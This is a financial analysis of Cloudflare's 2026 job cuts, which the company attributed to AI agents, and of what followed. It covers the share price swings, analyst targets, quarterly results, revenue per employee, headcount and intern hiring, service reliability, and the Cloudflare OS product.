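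Gross margin fell further short of expectations. Analysts had expected 75.1% on the adjusted measure, according to a StockStory article on Barchart, but Cloudflare reported 72.8%. Seifert attributed much of the decline to costs moving between accounting lines. Cloudflare's backlog of signed contracts it had yet to deliver also grew only 2% from the previous quarter, though it was 36% larger than a year earlier. Investing.com's *Piper Sandler raises Cloudflare stock price target on developer wins* listed slower backlog growth, gross margin and the timing of the job cuts among investors' concerns.

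The shares were also unusually expensive. They had gained 25% in the first five trading days of May, rising from a close of $204.97 at the end of April to $256.79. Part of that gain came on 5 May, when they rose 8.7% after good results from DigitalOcean, another cloud company. The $256.79 price was about 215 times the adjusted earnings per share that Cloudflare forecast for 2026. A price that high depends on many years of fast growth, so a small doubt about growth can lower it sharply. The fall on 8 May left the shares only 4% below their price at the end of April.

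Shares of Akamai, which competes with Cloudflare in delivering websites, rose about 20% the same day after it disclosed a seven-year, $1.8 billion contract with a leading AI company (Moadel, 2026, *Piper Sandler Hikes Cloudflare Price Target to $250 Despite 15% After-Hours Drop*). The wider industry therefore does not explain Cloudflare's fall. Some investors may have sold Cloudflare because Akamai had won that contract.

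### Three ways to read the fall

SiliconANGLE suggested that investors took the weak forecast and the job cuts together as a sign of slowing growth. Managers know more about a company's prospects than shareholders do, so investors who did not believe the explanation about AI agents might reasonably have wondered whether Cloudflare's leaders expected business to weaken. Prince had tried to prevent this worry by predicting a larger workforce in 2027. Revenue grew 36% in the second quarter, but nobody outside the company could have known that in May.

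The Next Web attributed the fall in the share price to doubt that a company that had just dismissed so many people could change how it worked and still grow as fast as investors expected. Estrada (2026), in *Cloudflare Q1 2026*, saw the main risk in customer support, the teams that set up new customers, and the teams that help existing customers get more from the product. Cloudflare had kept nearly all the salespeople with personal revenue targets, but even a good salesperson may not be enough to make a large customer renew if it waits weeks for help with its setup.

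The third view is that the shares would have fallen anyway. James Fish of the investment bank Piper Sandler was not surprised by the fall, because the price had risen so steeply before the results. StockStory, writing on Barchart, attributed the fall to gross margin, guidance and high expectations, and did not list the job cuts as a cause. It said cost reductions would more than offset the lower gross margin.

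The cuts save perhaps $165 million a year in salaries. Valued at 20 times that amount, the saving would add $3.3 billion, or nearly 4%, to the company's worth. If the cuts did push the shares down, investors must have feared that they would cause enough lost growth or disruption to outweigh this gain.

The cuts may have lowered the forecast, so the two may not be separate causes of the 23.6% fall in the share price. Hedberg asked Seifert on the call whether he had built any "conservatism" into the guidance because of the restructuring. Seifert replied that the company had tried to reflect "whatever residual risk remains" in its forecast for the rest of the year. A 1% allowance for disruption in second-quarter revenue would be nearly $7 million, several times the gap between the forecast and consensus. Without the cuts, Cloudflare might have forecast more than analysts expected. Seifert did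 not say how large the allowance was, so even someone who knew why each investor sold could not fully separate the effect of the cuts from that of the forecast.

### What analysts asked and wrote

Most of the questions on Cloudflare's call were about demand for AI services. Fish asked whether the company would build more capacity to run customers' AI models, as some competitors were doing. Seifert said nothing was holding the company back, and Prince argued that it could wait for demand before buying more chips because it used its existing chips more fully than larger rivals used theirs. Gabriela Borges of Goldman Sachs asked about the mix of chips and whether a new service from Anthropic was a threat. Fatima Boolani of Citi asked how much customers' use of AI agents would help the older products.

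The analysts who published notes the next day mostly kept their recommendations. Several raised their price targets, which are estimates of what a share will be worth, usually in a year's time:

| Analyst or firm | Recommendation | Price target |
|---|---|---|
| James Fish, Piper Sandler | Overweight (buy) | $250, up from $222 |
| Shyam Patil, Susquehanna | Neutral | $200, up from $190 |
| Oppenheimer | Outperform (buy) | $300, unchanged |
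| BTIG | Buy | $243 |

Fish and Patil both raised their price targets on the day the shares lost a quarter of their value, but their earlier targets had been well below the market price. Fish's new target of $250 was still below the share price before the results, and Patil's was more than $50 below it. Both analysts thought Cloudflare was worth somewhat more than they had previously thought, but also that investors had been paying too much for it.

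Fish called it "largely a perplexing quarter" that might remind some people of one three years earlier, but he still recommended buying when the shares fell. Oppenheimer was more positive. MT Newswires' *Cloudflare Seen Benefiting From AI-Driven Demand, Oppenheimer Says* (2026) reports that the firm considered the revenue guidance conservative, because it left out possible gains from new customer agreements and growing AI traffic, and expected the job cuts to help profit margins. Of the 29 analysts MarketBeat followed, 19 recommended buying, seven holding and three selling. Their average price target of $233.12 was 19% above the closing price on 8 May but 9% below the close on 7 May.

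### The recovery

The shares made up the whole loss in about a month, trading as high as $276.82 by 9 June, the day of the company's investor meeting, according to Investing.com's *Cloudflare Inc (NET)*. A later StockStory article on Barchart gives a June high of $272.66, which is probably the highest closing price. By 18 June the shares had fallen to $224.06. They had recovered again by 17 July, when TIKR's *Cloudflare Stock Is Priced Above Wall Street’s Own Target* (2026) gave a price of $277.66, three weeks before the company published its first results covering the period after the cuts.

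Cloudflare published those results on 6 August, and its shares rose more than 18% in after-hours trading. The company forecast third-quarter revenue of $736 million to $737 million, above the roughly $721 million analysts had expected. This time the gain lasted. The shares closed at $353.00 on 22 September and $348.38 on 13 October, according to MarketBeat's *Cloudflare (NET) Stock Price, News & Analysis*.

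Most of the gain then disappeared within a few weeks. StockStory's *Why are Cloudflare (NET) shares soaring today* (2026) linked the sell-off in technology shares to Democratic victories in the US midterm elections, which made investors fear new legal limits on AI data centres. On 5 November the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology companies, fell 7%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cloudflare hits $782M revenue with fastest growth in nearly four years* (2026). Cloudflare fell 8% that day, according to MarketWatch's *Cloudflare's stock mounts a big comeback after fastest sales surge* (2026). It closed at $244.51, down 21.2% in a week and again below its price before the job cuts, according to Ehsan's *Cloudflare Just Had Its “Best Quarter Ever” on the Day Tech Crashed* (2026).

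Cloudflare published its third-quarter results that evening. Revenue and the fourth-quarter forecast were both well above consensus, and the shares rose 14.7% after hours to $280.51. The next day they reached $287.34, an intraday price rather than a close, according to EconoTimes' *Cloudflare’s Friday Move Puts NET at $287.34, Up 17.76% Intraday* (2026). StockStory reported a rise of 8.7% to $295.27 on the following Monday morning, which implies a Friday close of about $272, up 11%. The after-hours figures in November therefore overstated the move, after understating it in May.

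The shares jumped again in early December after the US National Security Agency and large technology companies warned that AI threatened widely used encryption. Stock Analysis' *Cloudflare, Inc. (NET)* shows a close of $373.65 and a market value of $133.5 billion.

| Date in 2026 | Share price | Compared with 7 May |
|---|---|---|
| 7 May | $256.79 | |
| 8 May | $196.13 | −24% |
| 18 June | $224.06 | −13% |
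| 17 July | $277.66 | +8% |
| 22 September | $353.00 | +37% |
| 5 November | $244.51 | −5% |
| 20 November | $274.96 | +7% |
| Early December | $373.65 | +46% |

By November, the three analysts who had asked about the restructuring in May all recommended buying the shares. Google Finance lists price targets of $350 from Hedberg, $370 from Borg and $400 from Kalia. John DiFucci of Guggenheim still recommended selling, with a target of $190, which was below the share price after the fall in May.

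### Why the recovery does not settle the argument

Judged by the share price, the job cuts would have looked like a mistake on 8 May, a success in September, a mistake again on 5 November and an even bigger success a month later, though the decision itself had not changed. StockStory's articles also attribute some of the summer's share price moves to falling interest rates and a halt in fighting between the United States and Iran, neither of which was related to the job cuts.

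The good results in August and November are more relevant because investors were responding to the company's own performance, mostly its sales. But the share price cannot show how much Cloudflare would have sold with its old workforce. Customers were buying more protection against AI-driven attacks and more capacity for AI agents, and they might have done so without the cuts. The company was worth about $43 billion more in early December than before the cuts, many times any plausible value for the salaries it saved. The cuts could explain much of that increase only if they made Cloudflare grow faster.

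The most pessimistic investors in May feared that the cuts signalled an imminent slowdown, and the recovery shows they were wrong about the next two quarters. Damage to customer support could take longer to appear, because many large customers sign contracts for a year or more and cannot easily leave early.

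## What the results since May show

Cloudflare's first two sets of results since the job cuts came out on 6 August and 5 November 2026. The November results, which cover the third quarter, are the better test because most of those who lost their jobs on 7 May had left by the start of that quarter. They had worked for the first five weeks of the second quarter.

| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
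|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $639.8 million | $696.1 million | $782.5 million |
| Growth from a year earlier | 34% | 36% | 39% |
| Employees at end of quarter | 5,483 | 4,700 | |
| Gross margin, non-GAAP | 72.8% | 73.1% | 72.4% |
| Operating profit, non-GAAP | $73.1 million | $96.1 million | $137.1 million |
| Operating margin, non-GAAP | 11.4% | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| Operating loss, GAAP | $62.0 million | $205.7 million | $67.9 million |
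| Net loss, GAAP | $22.9 million | $170.0 million | $34.1 million |
| Free cash flow | $84.1 million | $56.4 million | $82.1 million |

The second-quarter results come from Cloudflare's August release, and SiliconANGLE reported both headcounts. For the third quarter, the margins and free cash flow come from AlphaSense's *Cloudflare Inc Earnings*, a summary of the investor call. The GAAP operating loss comes from 东方财富网's *Cloudflare第三季度总营收同比增长39%* (2026), a Chinese news report whose other figures agree with AlphaSense's. The net loss comes from dpa-AFX's *Cloudflare Q3 Loss Widens* (2026). The $143.7 million "net income" that AlphaSense lists for that quarter is the adjusted figure.

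### Revenue per employee

Headcount fell by 783 between March and June, 317 less than the 1,100 job cuts. Some employees had not left yet, new hires had replaced some who had, or both. SiliconANGLE reported that the remaining cuts were due by the end of September. Many of those may involve employees abroad with long notice periods or consultation rights.

Cloudflare's annualized revenue (quarterly revenue times four) per employee rose 27%, from about $467,000 in the first quarter to $592,000 in the second, based on headcount at the end of each quarter. Revenue grew only 9%, so most of the rise comes from the smaller headcount, which leaves out people who helped earn the second quarter's revenue before they left. Based on average headcount during each quarter, the figure rose 14%, from about $481,000 to $547,000.

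AlphaSense gives no headcount for the end of September. If Cloudflare still had 4,700 employees, annualised revenue per employee was about $666,000 in the third quarter. If the remaining cuts had reduced headcount to 4,400, the figure was about $711,000.

By either count, this is a big increase, but revenue per employee was already rising before Cloudflare adopted the agents. Ticker League's *Employee Count for Cloudflare (NET)* shows that it rose by between 7% and 16% every year from 2019 to 2025.

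The revenue increase does not help much in choosing between the two explanations. Revenue should keep growing if agents took over the work of the people who left, but also if Cloudflare never needed those people or if customers take a year or more to notice they are gone.

Rising demand could produce the same figures. Dollar-based net retention, which compares a group of customers' current spending with their spending a year earlier, rose from 118% in the first quarter to 120% in the second and 122% in the third. At 122%, existing customers' extra spending accounts for roughly 22 of the 39 percentage points of growth. A developer whose program runs twice as often can spend more on Workers without anyone at Cloudflare doing extra work.

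There were good reasons for demand to rise in 2026. Cloudflare (2026) wrote in its annual founders' letter in September that automated traffic was overtaking human activity on the internet. MarketWatch attributed the third-quarter growth to demand for protection against AI-driven attacks. Revenue growth also began to accelerate before the cuts, rising from 27% in the first quarter of 2025 to 34% in the fourth, according to Quartr.

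The same is true of Cloudflare's sales staff. Prince told investors in August that sales productivity had risen year over year for the tenth consecutive quarter, according to the transcript in AllMind AI's *Q2 2026 Cloudflare Inc Earnings Call*. That run began in early 2024, nearly two years before the "tipping point" of November 2025, so AI agents may have helped to continue it but cannot have started it.

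Cloudflare added more than 80,000 paying customers in the second quarter and more than 158,000 in the third. Most of them probably signed up online, which takes little staff time. But in the third quarter it also added a record 308 customers who pay more than $100,000 a year. Such customers usually need contracts, technical advice and help with setup, and Cloudflare won them with hundreds fewer people than it had in March. This is evidence against the fear that losing support staff would quickly hurt sales, regardless of why the company could spare them.

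### Costs and profits

Cloudflare recorded a $150.7 million restructuring charge in the second quarter, slightly more than it had estimated for the whole plan. StatementDog's *Cloudflare, Inc. (NET) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language record of the August investor call, puts the full-year cost at $165 million, or $150,000 for each of the 1,100 people laid off.

Adjusted operating margin leaves this charge out. It rose from 11.4% to 17.5% in two quarters, which looks like a quick payoff from the cuts. But Cloudflare's margin also rose during 2025, from 11.7% in the first quarter to 15.3% in the third, while the company was hiring. Comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier removes this pattern:

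| Change from a year earlier, non-GAAP | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross margin | −4.3 points | −3.2 points | −2.9 points |
| Operating expenses as a share of revenue | −4.0 points | −2.9 points | −5.1 points |
| Operating margin | −0.3 points | −0.3 points | +2.2 points |
| Operating expenses in dollars | +25% | +30% | +27% |

In the third quarter, operating expenses (sales, research and administration) still rose 27% from a year earlier, slightly faster than before the cuts. Cloudflare's margin improved because revenue grew even faster, by 39%.

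The cuts probably held expenses down. If the departing employees would have cost about $165 million a year, keeping them would have added as much as $41 million to the third quarter's expenses of about $430 million. Expenses would then have grown by about 39%, the same as revenue, and the adjusted operating margin would have been about 12%. This assumes that Cloudflare would have spent just as much on everything else, which is doubtful, since the cuts may have made some of that spending possible.

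The company's forecasts for 2026 point the same way. Subtracting forecast operating profit from forecast revenue gives the total it expected to spend, on the adjusted basis:

| Forecast for 2026 made in | Revenue | Operating profit, non-GAAP | Implied costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | $2,790 million | $380 million | $2,410 million |
| May | $2,809 million | $420 million | $2,390 million |
| August | $2,867 million | $444 million | $2,423 million |
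| November | $2,964 million | $463 million | $2,501 million |

By November, Cloudflare expected to spend about $91 million more than it had planned in February, before the cuts, based on the midpoints of the company's ranges. Delivering services to the extra customers explains perhaps half of that increase, since direct costs are about 27 cents of each dollar of revenue. The rest is operating expenses, even though the figures exclude severance and Cloudflare was no longer paying most of the people it cut.

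This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the sceptics' case, because a company that cut jobs mainly to spend less should be spending less than it had planned. The increase roughly fits Prince's account that Cloudflare was moving money from one kind of employee to another. But it also fits Borg's suggestion in May that the company was swapping salaries for AI tools, and some of it may be commission on record sales. Cloudflare does not report its spending on AI tools separately, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the money went back into pay.

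The results also fit part of the explanation from Morningstar's Khan, who thought Cloudflare was using salary savings to offset the rising cost of its network. If he was right, gross margin should fall while operating margin holds steady or rises. In August, management expected gross margin to stay about the same, according to StatementDog, but it fell by 0.7 percentage points in the following quarter. The direct cost of delivering the service was about 55% higher than a year earlier.

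However, Cloudflare did not need the salary savings to cover that increase, because revenue rose by about $220 million over the year while direct costs rose by roughly $77 million. The savings helped raise the operating margin, which is a weaker motive than protecting the company from a financial squeeze. The Decoder was therefore too quick to call the falling gross margin "a strong reason to cut payroll".

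Prince said in November that Cloudflare had accelerated its growth "while expanding profitability", according to 24/7 Wall St. That is true of the adjusted figures, but under standard accounting (GAAP), the third-quarter net loss was wider than a year earlier. The GAAP operating loss shrank only from 9.7% of revenue in the first quarter to 8.7% in the third.

The difference is in the costs that the adjusted results leave out. These were $135 million in the first quarter, $151 million in the second (not counting the restructuring charge) and $205 million in the third. Perhaps $14 million of the third-quarter total was the rest of the restructuring charge, but most of the total was presumably stock pay and the payroll taxes on it, which rise with the share price. A rough average suggests that the people who left had been receiving stock worth about $100 million a year. If so, larger costs elsewhere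 outweighed the saving.

Cloudflare now expects to make a GAAP profit in the fourth quarter of 2026, though in August its target was still 2028. It forecast an adjusted operating profit of $156 million to $157 million for the quarter, about $19 million more than in the third. That increase is not enough to erase the third quarter's $34.1 million net loss, so management must also expect the costs excluded from the adjusted figure to fall or other income to rise. A quarterly profit would be a milestone for a company that has never made a full-year profit, but it would be due in large part to sales that Cloudflare did not foresee in May. Since then, its 2026 forecast has risen by about $155 million for revenue and $43 million for operating profit.

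### Whether Cloudflare is rebuilding its workforce

Prince predicted on 7 May that Cloudflare would have more employees in 2027 than at any point in 2026. This is one of the few points on which the two explanations lead to different predictions. Cloudflare might return to its old size if it was replacing measurers with builders and sellers, but it would have little reason to do so if it had simply hired too many people or wanted a permanently smaller payroll.

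To exceed its March headcount of 5,483, Cloudflare would need to add about 800 people to the 4,700 it had in June, or nearly 1,100 if headcount later fell to 4,400. It added 893 in 2025. Cloudflare could meet the forecast by late 2027 if it grew at roughly its 2025 pace, but it would have to start soon.

According to AlphaSense, Prince said again in November that Cloudflare was shifting its hiring towards builders and sellers and using AI to make administrative work more efficient, rather than simply trying to reduce headcount. He had said in May that the company had a record number of open positions, which shows that it intended to hire but not whether it filled those jobs.

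BNP Paribas estimated that Cloudflare gained 586 engineers in the weeks after the cuts, The Next Web reported, but that figure seems too high given the June headcount. If total headcount fell by 783 while the number of engineers rose by 586, the number of other employees must have fallen by 1,369. That is about 270 more than the announced cuts could explain, even if no engineer lost a job and everyone affected had already left.

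Ordinary resignations could explain some of the gap. More likely, some of the engineers counted as new were existing employees who had changed their job titles on LinkedIn, or interns whom Cloudflare does not include in its headcount. Cloudflare may well have hired engineers quickly, but the figure of 586 is probably too high.

*Help build the future* (Russell, Knecht and Cheong, 2025) announced Cloudflare's goal of hiring "as many as 1,111 interns" during 2026. The company usually took about 60 a year, according to Information Age's *Cloudflare wants almost 2,000% more interns in 2026*. In October 2026, Cloudflare reported that more than 750 interns had worked across 48 teams, which was about two-thirds of the goal with three months of the year left, and more than 12 times the usual number.

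Cloudflare's goal of hiring 1,111 interns does not appear to have been a plan to replace the 1,100 experienced staff it cut with cheaper beginners. The company set the goal in September 2025, two months before Prince's tipping point. The interns also do much less work than 1,100 full-time employees would. If each stays for about three months, 750 interns do as much work in a year as about 190 full-time employees, and they are mostly learning the job. Cloudflare described the interns as "early-career builders", whereas Prince said most of those who left were measurers.

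The programme does show that Cloudflare was willing to spend money on junior programmers, who write the kind of routine code that AI agents handle well. In its October post, the company argued that "AI amplifies human potential, rather than replacing it", five months after attributing 1,100 job losses to AI. Prince could reply that AI amplifies builders' potential but replaces measurers. The number of interns Cloudflare hires permanently will be a useful sign.

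Cloudflare has also added people in smaller ways. In June it bought VoidZero, which makes a popular set of free tools for web developers. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cloudflare Bets a $78.9 Billion Valuation on a New Sales Chief* (2026) reported that the company announced a new head of global sales, Christian Smith, with its November results. Both moves fit the plan to invest in builders and sellers, but a growing technology company might have made either one anyway.

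Total headcount in 2027 will not be enough to settle the dispute, because it also matters which jobs Cloudflare fills. If the company returns to 5,500 employees by hiring engineers and salespeople, Prince's account will look much stronger, but if it hires accountants, auditors and project coordinators, the obvious conclusion will be that agents could not do their work. To tell which happened, outsiders would need Cloudflare to publish its headcount by function from before and after the cuts.

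### Service quality

Financial results are little help in judging whether Cloudflare's service has become more or less reliable. Neither the August results release nor AlphaSense's summary of the November call includes a count of outages that could be used to check Prince's claim in June of fewer incidents.

A single serious failure after May would not prove that the cuts were to blame, because Cloudflare also had outages before them. On 18 November 2025, an oversized bot-detection file caused software to fail across the network, and many websites were unavailable for hours. On 5 December, another faulty change caused errors for about 25 minutes. At the time of both outages, Cloudflare still had its larger workforce, including the internal auditors and managers it later cut.

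A few months without a large outage would not prove much either, because large outages are rare. A company that averages two a year, occurring at random, has about a 31% chance of going seven months without one. If job cuts doubled the rate, the chance would still be about 10%. Counts of smaller incidents would provide clearer evidence sooner, especially if they included how many customers each incident affected and how long it took to fix.

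Cloudflare added a record number of paying customers, and existing customers spent more. This is some indirect evidence that its service had not obviously deteriorated, because small customers who pay by credit card can usually leave at short notice. But neither figure is strong evidence about large customers tied to long contracts.

Critics had expected trouble with setting up new customers. According to AlphaSense, one of Smith's stated priorities as head of sales is "customer time-to-value", or how soon a new customer benefits from what it has bought. This may mean that Cloudflare sees room for improvement there, but it is not good evidence that the cuts caused delays, because most new heads of sales at software companies would probably name the same priority.

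The effect on financial controls will be easier to check. Cloudflare's annual report for 2026, due early in 2027, must include management's assessment of the controls behind its accounts and an opinion from its outside auditor. If management or the auditor reports a serious weakness, Prince's decision to hand much of internal audit to AI will be an obvious possible cause. A clean report would be mildly reassuring, but it wouldn't cover the many other risks that internal auditors examine.

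### Prince's claims about other companies

Prince also said that no US public company growing by more than 30% a year had cut more than 20% of its staff, and predicted that such cuts would become the norm within a year.

Cloudflare barely meets Prince's description. Its 1,100 cuts were 20.1% of the 5,483 people it had in March, but its headcount had fallen by only 14% by the end of June. Block cut about 40% of its staff ten weeks before Cloudflare did, so Prince's claim to be first depends on the growth rate he uses as the threshold.

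Unity, which makes software for building video games, may be an earlier example. In January 2024 it announced plans to cut about a quarter of its staff while its reported revenue was growing by well over 30%. Most of that growth came from a merger, so Prince could reasonably say it does not count. His claim is probably right about companies growing that fast through their own sales, but it shows only that the cut was unusual, which the sceptics never disputed.

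His prediction has not come true yet, though it has until May 2027. GitLab and Coinbase made smaller cuts than Cloudflare. PayPal was reportedly planning a cut about as large, but it was growing far more slowly than Cloudflare. More companies cited AI for some of their cuts during 2026, but that is very different from dismissing a fifth of the staff while sales are growing fast.

The prediction will be hard to judge even next May. Few large listed companies grow by more than 30% a year, so three or four big cuts could look like a trend. Companies can also shrink without announcing a big cut, by not replacing people who leave. If AI lets most of them do that, Prince will have been right about AI even though companies didn't respond to it as he predicted.

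### Cloudflare OS as a product

Cloudflare has since begun offering customers Cloudflare OS, the system its own staff use to run AI agents. Jones and Carter presented it as a product in August, and on 1 October the company opened a waitlist for a version it would run for customers. It advertised this version as an "agent workspace" for everyone in an organisation and said customers would be able to launch it "in a few clicks".

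This gives Cloudflare a commercial interest in attributing the job cuts to AI. It sells software for AI agents, so it benefits if customers believe that the same software let it grow faster with a fifth fewer people. Saying that it had hired too many administrators would help it much less. Cloudflare can now present its own reorganisation almost as a product demonstration, though it already had some commercial interest in May, when it was selling developers the tools to build agents.

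Cloudflare's commercial interest is a reason to be careful with its figures on its own use of the system, such as Rhea's estimate that the system saved sales staff more than 10,000 hours in a month. He published that estimate in the same month as the product announcement. The interest does not make the explanation false, however. Companies often sell tools they first built for themselves, and it would be odd to launch one that had failed internally.

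Customers may eventually provide better evidence. A bank or retailer can measure how long its finance department takes to close the books before and after adopting Cloudflare OS, and it has no product to promote by exaggerating the result. But if it also cuts jobs, its managers will have the same reason as Cloudflare's to credit AI.
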